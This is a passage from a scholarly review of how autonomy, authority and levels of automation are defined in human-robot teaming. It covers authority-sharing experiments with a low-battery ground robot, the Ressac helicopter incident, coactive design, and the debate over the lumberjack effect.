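If the operator then drives too close to an obstacle, the safe distance that the plan depends on no longer exists, which is a destruction conflict. If the planner can't solve this under the existing rights, it may look for plans that change them. In this example, the robot first gains preemption over the steering, which briefly puts both agents in competition, and the operator then loses preemption. The robot takes the steering and restores the safe distance. If no plan works even with new rights, the planner has to give up at least one goal.

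After the emergency, the robot releases the steering and the operator can drive again. In the French account, the robot keeps its new right of preemption and the operator keeps only access, but in the English account by Mercier and colleagues, the robot's gain is temporary. If the robot keeps preemption, the operator can no longer interrupt it on the way to the waypoint, so one driving error has changed who has the final say over the steering.

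### Two experiments on a low battery

Mercier and colleagues tested part of this approach with a ground robot that searched for targets. Its operator could not see it directly and had to steer it by hand to identify each target. While the operator was doing this, an experimenter simulated a battery fault and the robot started to drive back to base. On the display, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the driving mode blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "return to base" appeared.

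In the first experiment, 10 of the 14 participants did not understand what had happened and persisted with the target. Nine of them were still in conflict with the robot after 50 seconds. The other four worked out the reason within 6 to 35 seconds. The robot also persisted, because nothing in its software accounted for the operator's resistance.

An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. All four who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other sign. Seven of the ten who didn't understand had looked at one or more signs. Two of these seven had seen both the new driving mode and the words "return to base", so they had evidence of what the robot was doing, but they had missed the battery icon, which explained why.

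Tessier and Dehais attribute this behavior to attentional tunneling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one task that they miss or disregard other information. Someone in this state may also ignore an additional alarm, so it can be more effective to remove whatever has captured their attention.

The second experiment, with 12 participants, used this method. When the eye tracker indicated that the operator had missed the relevant signs, the system removed the video for 4 seconds and displayed a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Ten participants gave up control immediately. The other two took 26 and 50 seconds. Both said they had understood the message but thought the battery would last long enough for them to stay near the targets. All 12 looked at all three signs after the message.

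The difference between the experiments is large, even for such small groups. But the second had no concurrent control group that faced the same conflict without the message, so differences in participants or procedure may have contributed. The times aren't directly comparable either, because in the second experiment they were measured from the message rather than from the start of the conflict. The counts also vary between publications. For what appear to be the same experiments, Tessier and Dehais report that 9 of 13 participants showed attentional tunneling and that 9 of 11 gave up control immediately after the message.

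The results support the display more than the definition of authority. A simpler program could have shown the same message whenever the battery was low and the operator was still steering. Testing the definition would have required comparing the controller with such a program, or keeping the message the same and varying the rights. The resource graph was still useful because it linked the fault in the energy supply to the robot's new plan, and the message reported both. It remains unclear whether operators needed the graph or only a clear explanation.

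The experiment may not have tested a transfer of authority. According to Mercier and colleagues, the robot had preemption over the steering when it sent the message, and the operator had only access. The robot could therefore have taken the steering and kept it, yet one participant kept some control for 26 seconds and another for 50. The operators seem to have given way because of the message, not because the robot overruled them. Mercier and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether the robot could adapt when an operator took over unexpectedly, or take charge when an operator stopped responding.

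The two participants who stayed near the targets also make it hard to count persistence as an error, because they knew about the fault and made a different judgment about the battery. A better display could correct a misunderstanding but not settle that disagreement.

### Conflicts that clear rights don't prevent

A human and a machine can come into conflict even when everyone knows who has authority. *What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes a July 2011 test flight of an unmanned helicopter called Ressac. The helicopter was to fly to three waypoints in turn. A safety pilot always had the right to take over and could cut off the automatic control with a switch.

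It began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land the helicopter. On the way down, the pilot accidentally flew over the first waypoint. The software, which could not detect the position of the switch, recorded that the first leg was complete. When the rain stopped, the pilot returned control to the software, and the helicopter set off for the second waypoint. The crew had expected it to resume the first leg, so they thought it was malfunctioning and began to panic.

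The conflict arose because the crew and the software had different information about the stage of the mission. Nobody disputed the pilot's right to take control or give it back. Pizziol and colleagues propose that the two parties either make such changes jointly or inform each other of them. They add that informing a human may not work, because people can miss or misinterpret the message. In the first battery experiment, for example, some operators looked at the signs without understanding them.

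The later paper *Toward a Petri Net Based Model to Control Conflicts of Autonomy* returns to the word autonomy but applies it to more than rights. It represents a system's autonomy with three sets of knowledge: competence, availability and prescription. Conflicts can arise over any of them. The model covers humans as well as machines, and its example is a driver in a car with automatic speed control.

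Roughly, competence is what an agent is able to do, availability is whether it can do it now, and prescription is what it is supposed to do. The fire-search robot's operator may be competent to choose an entrance and responsible for doing so, but busy with another robot. The authority model would show that the operator has the necessary rights, and Bradshaw's categories would show that the choice is permitted. Availability adds that the operator cannot make the choice now, so the robot has to wait. The robot can also be competent but unavailable, for example when its navigation software works but its battery is empty.

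### Who may reassign authority

Mercier and colleagues described how rights over a resource can change, but not who ought to be able to change them. They called the criteria that would justify a gain or loss of authority "meta-authority" and left them to future work. In *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), they criticized a design by Schurr and colleagues that could detect disagreements between a human and an agent, because it didn't settle which of them should have priority. Their own model records who has priority at each moment, but it leaves open the similar question of who should be able to change that priority.

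The operator and the robot could each hold any right over the steering, but in practice the robot had more power to reassign those rights. The authority controller and the planner both ran on the robot, and together they could take preemption away from the operator when they found no other plan. This departed from the position of 2008, when Mercier and colleagues wrote that the operator remained in charge because the agent would always adjust its plan to the operator's.

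Other systems let people overrule the software. Friday's users could forbid it to take certain actions, whatever its calculations recommended. For Ressac, regulations required a safety pilot who could always take over, and neither the software nor the other pilots could remove that right. Such a fixed rule is clear, but it protects the mission only if the person who holds the right uses it well. In contrast, the authority model allows the robot to overrule an operator who is about to cause a collision, but the robot may be wrong about the obstacle.

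People may be willing to accept some initiative from a robot. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* reports an experiment in which people worked with a robot that could decide and act independently in the interests of the team. They accepted this, found the robot easier to interact with, and regarded it more as a member of the team. The robot was helping with a shared goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the same people would accept one that took control away from them.

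Suppose the fire-search robot has taken preemption over the steering to avoid a collision, and the operator wants it back. The authority model can represent the return as a loss for the robot and a gain for the operator, but it doesn't determine whether the operator may demand the right, whether the robot may refuse while it still detects a danger, or whether the robot's designers should have decided this before the mission.

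## The dispute over levels and the turn to interdependence, 2011 to 2024

A group led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw et al., 2011) that the word "autonomy" mixes a robot's authority, meaning what it may do, with what it can do. They used this distinction to criticize levels of autonomy. They wanted designers to start from interdependence, the ways in which human and machine rely on each other in joint work.

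### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Self-sufficiency is an agent's ability to do a task without help. Self-directedness is its freedom to choose its own goals or actions. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient at cleaning a room. A Mars rover is far more capable, but NASA's engineers controlled it tightly, so it had little self-directedness.

*Coactive Design*, an early paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues on their approach, traces similar earlier distinctions to Bradshaw's descriptive and prescriptive dimensions of autonomy and to Castelfranchi's separation of independence from autonomy of delegation. The paper draws the two properties as perpendicular axes because an agent can gain one without the other.

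*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) includes a diagram that labels the typical problem with each combination. The table applies those labels to the robot that looks for fires.

| | Low self-directedness | High self-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low self-sufficiency** | Burden: the operator has to steer a robot that can't find its own way. | Over-trust: the robot may enter the unmapped area without asking, but can't recognize a hole in the floor. |
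| **High self-sufficiency** | Under-use: the robot could find a safe entrance, but the operator sets every waypoint. | Opacity: the robot enters safely without asking, and the operator doesn't know where it is. |

Giving the robot standing permission to enter would move it from the left column to the right without making it more capable. A single scale of autonomy would show the increase, but not whether the operator could trust the robot with the added autonomy.

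Opacity is a different kind of problem from the other three. Over-trust and under-use are mismatches between a robot's ability and its freedom, but a robot with both need not be hard to follow, since it could report every turn. The label is a prediction about machines whose designers worked on independence and neglected communication.

Johnson and colleagues use level 6 of the ten-level scale to show how far the two meanings can diverge. In their version, the human asks for options, asks the computer to select one and approves the selection, and the computer does the rest. The level's rank suggests a semi-autonomous machine. The machine is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it does all the work of the task, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it does nothing until the human starts it.

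How autonomous a machine is also depends on how large a task the observer has in mind. In the Urban Challenge, a driverless car race run by the US defense research agency DARPA, some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at completing the course and fully autonomous at following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Antsaklis's later definition reflects the same point by requiring a stated set of goals and uncertainties.

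### The case against levels

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* objects, among other things, that the scale combines two kinds of function in one list: parts of the task itself (getting options, selecting one and starting the action) and ways for two parties to coordinate (requesting, approving and reporting). A machine may be good at one kind and bad at the other.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A computer that only collects options ranks below one that selects an option. But if the computer collecting options filters them before the human sees them, and the human has no other way to find out what they are, it may influence the outcome more than one that selects. For example, at the edge of the unmapped area, the fire-search robot could show its operator only one of three entrances.

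Part of the trouble comes from applying the scale too broadly. The original title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole activities in which teams of people and machines carry out many steps at once. Johnson and colleagues add that designers cannot use a level to predict the effects of a change and can only build different versions and compare them.

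A US military advisory committee reached a similar conclusion a year later. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had paid for, and found them "not particularly helpful" to design. It gave three main reasons:

- Levels direct attention to the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator.
- They imply that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps.
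- They imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it may perform several functions at once, each with a different division of work.

The Board especially criticized development plans that treated levels as milestones. It argued that programs aiming for the next level produced specific functions instead of a dependable combination of human and machine, and that extra staff then had to fill the gaps between those functions. It blamed popular versions of Sheridan's work for this more than the work itself, which had offered terms for describing how a human and machine were interacting at a given moment.

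It recommended that the Department abandon levels and examine each design from three angles. For the fire-search robot, a designer would first ask who benefits from each automated function: the person driving the robot, the leader who assigns buildings to search, or the commander who sends the fire crew. The designer would then ask how the division of work changes between setting out, searching and returning. Finally, the designer would consider trade-offs, such as efficiency against thoroughness. A robot that follows its search plan efficiently may be slow to detect that a spreading fire has made the plan useless.

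The Board reviewed studies and programs but did not compare programs that used levels with similar programs that didn't. Its claim that levels caused brittle designs and higher staffing is therefore an informed judgment, not a measured effect. Rushed wartime deployment, which the Board also describes at length, could have caused the same problems.

The Board called the effort to define autonomy a waste of time and money, but it still needed a definition, so it counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. This definition helps a buyer list what the software does. However, it also makes a thermostat autonomous, and it doesn't distinguish a robot that can find an entrance from one that is allowed to use it.

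The Board's report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), in which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues listed the misconceptions they thought most damaging. The first two were that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development plans. Another was that autonomy is a "widget", a component that engineers can add to a vehicle. The other four were that machines can be fully autonomous, that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to collaborate, that more autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human capability, and that full autonomy is always desirable.

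The two documents draw on the same school of thought, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. The Board cites several works by David Woods, who wrote the *Myths* with three others. Woods and Klaus Christoffersen had earlier criticized what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a human's activity without changing the rest of the work.

### Designing for interdependence

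Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design as an alternative. It keeps the axes of self-sufficiency and self-directedness and adds a third, how well an agent supports interdependence. An agent supports interdependence by helping others and by being able to use their help. An operator's advice on a robot's route, for example, is useless unless the robot's navigation software can accept it.

A second paper with the main title *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), gives the fullest account of interdependence. It distinguishes hard dependencies, which the parties have to manage if they are to do the job at all, from soft ones, which give them a chance to do it better. The fire-search robot has a hard dependency on the charging station and a soft one on the operator's messages about changes in the wind, since it can search without them.

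A small pilot study suggests that people constantly attend to soft dependencies. Twelve people, in teams of two to eight, collected colored blocks from rooms in a computer game. Each player could see only the contents of the room they were in. About 60% of their communication was reports on their progress or on what they had seen, which the task did not strictly require. All the teams were human-only, and the study did not test whether teams that talked more did better.

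Managing one dependency can create another. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to navigate, but the person now has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a robot that can ask its operator about an entrance gets a better judgment of it, but comes to depend on the radio link and on the operator having time to answer.

Johnson and colleagues set three requirements for managing such relationships. Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's condition and knowledge. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning. Directability means that each party can influence the other's actions, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning. Designers should aim for enough of each rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

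### One row for the unmapped area

The designer fills in an interdependence analysis table to find out what a particular design requires. The left-hand columns divide the job into tasks and list the capacities each task needs. The other columns show alternative ways to share each task, with one party performing it and others supporting.

The designer records the assessment in colors, which mean different things for the two roles. For the performer, green means able to do the task, yellow not fully reliable, orange able to do only part of it, and red unable to do it. For a supporter, green means that help would improve efficiency, yellow that it would improve reliability, orange that it is necessary, and red that the supporter cannot help.

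The row below covers one capacity the fire-search robot needs to enter the unmapped area. It adapts an example that Johnson and colleagues took from Terrence Fong's 2001 work, in which a robot asked a human whether it could drive through an obstacle.

| Capacity needed | Robot decides | Operator supports | Operator decides | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an entrance is safe | Yellow: usually right | Yellow: can catch mistakes | Orange: good judgment, but no direct view | Orange: must supply the images |

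The two arrangements fail in different ways because the robot can decide without the operator's help, but the operator can't see the site, and so can't decide, without the robot's. The earlier coding, level 5 automation, records that the operator must approve the entrance but not why approval is useful or what the operator needs in order to give it.

Suppose the designer chooses to let the operator check the robot's judgment. Three requirements follow:

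- For observability, the operator needs to see the entrance and how confident the robot is that it is safe. The robot needs to know whether the operator is available.
- For predictability, the robot should always stop at the same boundary and ask. It could also give a minute's notice, so that the operator can finish another job.
- For directability, the operator's answer has to change the robot's plan. A choice of entrances would allow more useful direction than a yes or no.

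The designer can also use the row to examine a proposed change. With standing permission to enter, the robot would not have to wait, but if it also stopped sending images, the operator could no longer catch its mistakes. In a third design, the robot enters without waiting but keeps sending images and obeys a stop command. All three designs use the same sensors and navigation software.

If the radio link fails, the operator's support turns red in the table. The operator can no longer decide, so the decision falls to a robot that is usually right. The table shows this loss before the mission, but it doesn't determine whether "usually right" is good enough to let the robot go in.

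The colors also depend on the designer's judgment. Two designers might disagree about whether to rate the robot green or yellow, and Johnson and colleagues give no threshold for reliability. Testing could supply one, for example by counting how many of 100 entrances the robot judges correctly.

### The method in a competition

The IHMC team used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 DARPA competition for software that controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Twenty-six teams had to make the robot cross difficult ground, attach a hose to a tap, and get into a car and drive it. Signals took at least half a second to arrive, and DARPA restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth so that its operator could stay involved. It won with 52 of a possible 60 points, 13 more than the second team.

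The method changed how the team approached the hose task. The team first recorded a successful sequence of movements for grasping the hose and played it back automatically. This often failed because the robot couldn't verify its grasp and the operator had no chance to. The team then let the operator preview each step, but a failed step still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

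During the five hose runs, the operator used 50 of these scripts and let half of them run without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and 1% by manually controlling individual joints, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the joint commands.

The victory is good evidence that a closely supervised robot can beat more independent ones with a half-second delay. It is weaker evidence for coactive design, because the teams differed in skill, software and preparation, and no team built the same system without coactive design. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method.

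### Raising autonomy in a joint task

The group's 2012 experiment tested the narrower claim that giving an agent more autonomy doesn't always improve a team if the designer neglects interdependence. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played the colored-block game with a software agent as partner. Each pair had to deliver blocks from nine rooms in a set order of colors. Neither partner could see the other, or any blocks outside the room it was in.

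Every participant played under four conditions:

1. The human directed each of the agent's actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. The agent combined some actions, so that one command sent it to a room and through the door.
3. The agent could find or deliver a color on command, and chose which rooms to search.
4. The agent also chose whether to find or deliver, and needed only one command to pursue the whole goal.

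*RT4T*, a later paper about the software by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, matches the first condition to the lowest of Sheridan's levels and the fourth to the highest. The agent carried out its task without mistakes. It reported when it had finished a command, but not what it had seen or was planning. Johnson and colleagues expected performance to rise with autonomy at first, as the agent became less of a burden, and then to fall as it became harder to follow.

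Participants' rankings matched both parts of this explanation. At each step, they found the agent less demanding but were less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were statistically significant, with test statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness against a threshold of 7.8. Sixty-three percent thought the team had performed best under the third condition, and 17% chose the fourth.

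The errors followed the same pattern. The two players rarely duplicated work by carrying blocks of the same color, except under the fourth condition. The agent also blocked its partner's way into rooms most often under that condition. Players lost ten blocks in all, five under the fourth condition and three under the first, but that is too few to support a strong conclusion on its own.

The result for speed is inconclusive. Average completion time was longer under the fourth condition than the third, as predicted, but the differences between conditions were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that the fourth condition was not the fastest for 83% of participants (20 people), but with four conditions, the figure expected by chance is 75% (18 people).

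The experiment also shows a limit of neglect tolerance as a measure, since an agent can be busy and independent without adding to what the team achieves. The agent in the fourth condition could work without attention indefinitely, and it spent much less time idle than the agent in the first. Yet the teams didn't finish significantly sooner, and the numbers of rooms the two players visited and blocks they delivered were about the same in every condition.

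Johnson and colleagues deliberately gave the agent no way to share what it knew, so their result doesn't show that autonomy itself makes an agent hard to follow. To separate the effect of autonomy from that of missing communication, an experiment would need a fifth condition in which the most autonomous agent also told its partner which block it was fetching. If the problems disappeared, the third axis of coactive design would explain them better than the level of autonomy does.

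### Levels as predictors

The critics of 2011 and 2012 said levels of automation gave designers little help. Meanwhile, other researchers had been testing whether the level predicts how well people perform, particularly when the automation fails.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that automated the task to different degrees. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They also had poorer situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening and what it implies. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively making decisions to passively watching the system make them. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved, reduced the problem.

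In *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000), Kaber, Onal and Endsley studied a robot closer to those in supervisory control, a simulated remote manipulator that handled nuclear materials under an operator's supervision. Higher levels of automation improved performance and reduced workload in normal operation, but lower levels, which kept the human more involved, were better when the automation failed.

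Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked designs by degree of automation, which rises when the computer does more within a stage or takes over a later stage, such as deciding instead of analyzing. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after an automation failure got worse. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

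The losses were most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. The fire-search robot would make this change if it went from marking hot spots for the operator to deciding which of them need the fire crew. If the meta-analysis applies to this robot, the work would then go faster, but the operator would respond more slowly or less well if the software mistook steam for smoke.

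This is a success for levels, since it gives designers the kind of forecast that Johnson and colleagues said was missing. But the forecast is mostly about direction. A designer may know that a higher degree makes failures harder to handle without knowing whether the operator will need 2 more seconds or 20. Many of the experiments also used simplified tasks and participants who didn't do such work for a living.

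### The exchange that Kaber began

David Kaber had helped to produce the evidence for levels, but in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Kaber argued that the frameworks assumed too much about how people would respond to them. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Kaber proposed improving levels rather than abandoning them. Researchers would describe in detail how people behave at each level and use those descriptions to build better guidance for design. Kaber's example was a more specific version of the levels used for automated cars.

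Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning wanted to go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, whose subtitle suggested throwing the baby out with the bathwater. They asked why their field remained attached to a model of "questionable predictive value". They doubted that the existing data could support decisions about complex workplaces, or that levels were useful for designing highly automated systems.

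Christopher Wickens, who had helped to devise the four-stage model in 2000, defended it. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), a reply released before the special issue, he argued that researchers could answer some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in places and elaborating it in others. This is a fair reply to Kaber, but it doesn't answer the doubt about whether results from simple tasks apply to a control room.

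Jamieson and Skraaning reported evidence on that point in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied professional operators in a simulator of an industrial process, where the work was much closer to a real job than in most earlier experiments. They did not find the predicted trade-off and concluded that the lumberjack effect might not apply to such settings.

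Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. They objected to Jamieson and Skraaning's choice of automation type and measure of situation awareness. The experiment also lacked a measure of routine performance, so it could not show the benefit side of the trade-off. They also argued that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the effect.

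Their other concern was statistical power, the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that exists. Professional operators are scarce, so realistic studies tend to be small. Suppose a higher degree of automation slows people's response to a failure by half a standard deviation. An experiment that tests 12 operators under both conditions would detect that slowdown only about a third of the time. It would need about 34 operators to detect it four times out of five.

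This reply weakens the conclusion that the trade-off is absent from complex work, but it doesn't show that the trade-off exists there. Experienced operators may notice failures that students miss, and they work with procedures, alarms and colleagues that most laboratory tasks leave out. The effect might therefore be real in the laboratory but too small to matter in a control room. A larger study with professionals and agreed measures could settle this. Current evidence supports the trade-off for simple tasks, but its size in professional work remains uncertain.

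By 2024 the dispute had moved to what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson objected that researchers had defined it too narrowly. In a typical experiment, the automation stops or gives a wrong answer, and researchers time the human's response. In industry, automation can also cause trouble while every component works as designed, because of how systems interact, or because people misread the software or it misinterprets their actions. The unmanned helicopter Ressac had this kind of failure when it skipped part of its route after a safety pilot accidentally flew over a waypoint.

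The objection makes the trade-off harder to state as well as to test. The fire-search robot's software might crash, mistake steam for smoke, or correctly follow a search order that the operator has forgotten. A high degree of automation could slow the operator's response to the mistake about steam but make no difference to the crash, which any operator would notice. A defender of levels could accept this and make a separate prediction for each kind of failure. But each prediction would then depend on the failure and the display as well as the level, which is close to what the advocates of interdependence had been saying.

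None of these experiments tests whether levels are a good definition of autonomy. To predict performance, researchers need only rank designs by how much of the work the computer does, and they could call that quantity "assistance" without changing the results. Whether or not the lumberjack effect exists, the scale mixes decisions with reporting, and level 5 correctly describes a robot that waits for approval.

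## Autonomy against automation in human-machine teams, 2014 to 2024

While human-factors researchers argued over levels, others asked whether a machine that does a person's job is a tool or a member of the team. Research on human-autonomy teaming studies humans and autonomous agents that work as one team, each with its own role. Researchers in this field had to distinguish automation, meaning a tool, from autonomy, meaning a possible teammate, because many writers had used the two words interchangeably. Without that distinction, nobody could tell which results from about 40 years of experiments on people and automation were evidence about teams.

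Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also give a psychological reason for distinguishing autonomy from automation. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in an elevator. The same pilot would probably be afraid to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, although both the autopilot and the drone are sophisticated machines on which the pilot's life depends. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to believe that the drone will help when it matters. Lyons and colleagues think that when people can't verify what a machine will do, they rely on habits of cooperation that evolved among humans. If so, experiments with autopilots may not predict how people work with the drone. But the drone is also newer and its job more dangerous, which could explain the pilot's fear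 even if autonomy and automation don't differ in kind.

### Where each line falls

In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers reject a handbook's classification of robots as a kind of automation. They consider robots a separate technology because robots can move around, handle objects and interact socially, though they admit that the boundary is blurred. Their distinction does not require a robot to be autonomous.

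"Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction" (2014) treats autonomy as a continuum, which it divides into ten levels. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan, and act to reach a task-specific goal without external control. The robot may create the goal or receive it from someone else.

| Level | Name | How human and robot divide the work |
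|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | The human senses, plans and acts. |
| 2 | Teleoperation | The human plans and steers, and the robot helps carry out the action. |
| 3 | Assisted teleoperation | The human steers, but the robot can step in, for example to avoid a collision. |
| 4 | Batch processing | The human sets the goal and the plan, and the robot carries them out. |
| 5 | Decision support | Both work out plans, the human chooses one, and the robot carries it out. |
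| 6 | Shared control, human initiative | The robot does the task, and the human may step in with new goals or plans. |
| 7 | Shared control, robot initiative | The robot does the task, and asks the human for help if it has difficulty. |
| 8 | Executive control | The human gives a high-level goal, and the robot does the rest. |
| 9 | Supervisory control | The robot does the whole task while the human monitors it and can override it. |
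| 10 | Full autonomy | The robot does the whole task without human intervention. |

Unlike the ten levels of 1978, these levels don't depend on what the machine reports. But they don't distinguish needing help from needing permission. The fire-search robot asks about an entrance because it needs approval, not because it is in difficulty. Its question looks like level 7, but the operator's choice decides the plan, which is closer to level 5.

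David Kaber's 2018 framework distinguishes autonomy from automation much more strictly. In a summary of a talk on this research, Kaber (2026, *David Kaber Abstracts*) lists three requirements for autonomy: the agent must be viable in its context, govern itself in forming goals, and perform defined tasks independently. Kaber adds that an autonomous agent should not place the same demands on people as automated agents do.

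The fire-search robot is fairly viable, since it drives home when its battery runs low. It works independently for 8 minutes at a time, but then needs 2 minutes of the operator's attention, and it can't decide to do anything other than look for fires. By Kaber's standard, it is automated rather than autonomous. *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* accepts similar requirements for autonomy and concludes that agents in a human-autonomy team have no dependence relationships of the kind found in supervisory control, which makes "a supervised autonomous agent" close to a contradiction.

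The rule about demands is hard to accept as a test for teammates. Human colleagues ask questions, need briefing and interrupt each other. Coactive design aims to support such exchanges, and a robot that never asked or interrupted would be difficult to work with. Whether the robot sets its own goals is a better test, but the result depends on which goals count. If the operator let the robot choose which building to search first, the robot would be setting its own goals, though smaller ones.

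Lyons and colleagues distinguish autonomy from automation by the machine's ability to go beyond its program. Automation does a narrow, well-defined job and may have some flexibility in how it does it, but has no authority to decide in which situations it operates. An autonomous system can learn, respond to situations it wasn't designed for, and to some extent direct its own actions. They also praise a definition by McNeese and colleagues, in which autonomy is technology able to do the task work and teamwork of a human teammate. That definition is circular when used to study whether autonomous agents make good teammates, because an agent that couldn't do a teammate's work wouldn't count as autonomous.

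The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on the state of research in the field, also defines autonomy by how a system responds to situations that its designers did not program or anticipate. Its glossary departs from this definition twice, describing fully automated tasks as autonomous and defining "flexible autonomy" as automation whose level can change over time for different functions. The second phrase makes sense if "autonomy" there means the computer's share of the work, as it did in research on adjustable autonomy, but then the glossary uses the same word for both that share and a way of responding to unanticipated situations.

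Coping with the unanticipated is also an imprecise criterion, because whether a situation was anticipated depends on how broadly it is described. Suppose a burning crate blocks the fire-search robot's path and the robot plans a detour. Its designers didn't foresee this crate, but they did foresee blocked paths, which is why they gave it a planner. The robot therefore counts as autonomous if the situation is described as a burning crate in its way, and as automated if it is described as a blocked path.

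### A definition put to work

To review the experiments on human-autonomy teams, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues had to turn a definition into a rule for sorting studies. An agent counted only if it had some self-government and a distinct role that would otherwise need a person. The humans and the agent also had to depend on each other in pursuing a common goal. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), the record of the review's data, reports that 76 articles qualified.

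In their review, O'Neill and colleagues measured an agent's self-government on a ten-level scale derived from Sheridan and Verplank's. To count as autonomous, an agent had to reach at least level 5, where the computer carries out its proposal if the human approves. They reasoned that people would not see an agent below that level as acting on its own initiative. They called levels 5 and 6 partial autonomy and levels 7 to 10 high autonomy.

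The scale doesn't quite support that reasoning, because neither level 4, where the computer only recommends an option, nor level 5 specifies whether the computer provides information unprompted. A level 4 program might warn of a spreading fire before anyone asks, while a level 5 program might wait for a request.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment, each participant monitored four agents that looked for targets. The agents worked at levels 1, 4, 5 and 7 in turn. At level 4, they suggested what kind of target they had found, and the human decided. At level 5, they marked the target themselves, and the human confirmed or changed the mark. By O'Neill's cut-off, this small change makes the agents teammates rather than tools, although the experimenters called them teammates at every level.

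A stricter cut-off at level 7 would exclude much of the evidence. Of the 76 articles, 31 studied partial autonomy, 26 studied high autonomy, 15 compared several levels, and four gave too little detail to classify, so between 26 and 45 would remain. The excluded articles would include studies of RoboLeader, a program that suggests new routes for a convoy and makes the change when its human partner approves. The remaining articles would provide little evidence about agents that wait for permission, as many supervised machines do.

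A cut-off at level 4 would instead admit advisory systems, such as the cockpit warning that tells pilots to climb or descend, and some older research on decision support. Findings about teams would then partly repeat findings about automation, and researchers could not use them to test whether the two differ. The middle position is a reasonable compromise, but the size of the field depends on where the cut-off is set.

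The review's other inclusion rules shaped the evidence as much as the level of autonomy did. O'Neill and colleagues excluded physical robots because a robot's body might affect people in its own way, so they would have left out the fire-search robot at any level. All 76 articles reported simulations, and 45 of them studied one human with one agent. In some, a hidden person played the agent. Those experiments can show how people treat what they believe is a machine, but not what an autonomous machine can contribute.

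### A washing machine, a scouting mission and a cruise missile

Tessier and Dehais use three cases to distinguish automation from autonomy. A washing machine is automated because it replaces a manual process with fixed steps. A scouting mission calls for autonomy because the machine has to perform like a human, not just work without one. They class a cruise missile as automatic. The table applies the tests above to a basic version of each case, where the scout is a robot that reports to a ground crew.

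| Test | Washing machine | Scouting robot | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it handle situations its designers didn't anticipate? | No | Perhaps, if it can replan | No |
| Does it form its own goals? | No | Only smaller ones, such as where to look next | No |
| Does it reach level 5? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a role in a team whose members depend on each other? | No | Yes | No |

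The level is the least useful test, because all three machines pass it. A washing machine runs its whole program without human approval, and a missile that nobody can recall is at level 10. Both fall outside O'Neill's definition only because nobody works with them towards a shared goal while they run. So the teamwork criteria mostly determine which machines meet the definition, and they describe how people work with a machine more than the machine itself.

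The first two cases also compare a device with a job. A robot could do a scouting mission by driving a stored route and taking a photograph at every stop, which would be as automated as a wash cycle. The fire-search robot would be just as automated if its operator fixed every waypoint and switched off its planner.

### Six forms instead of one line

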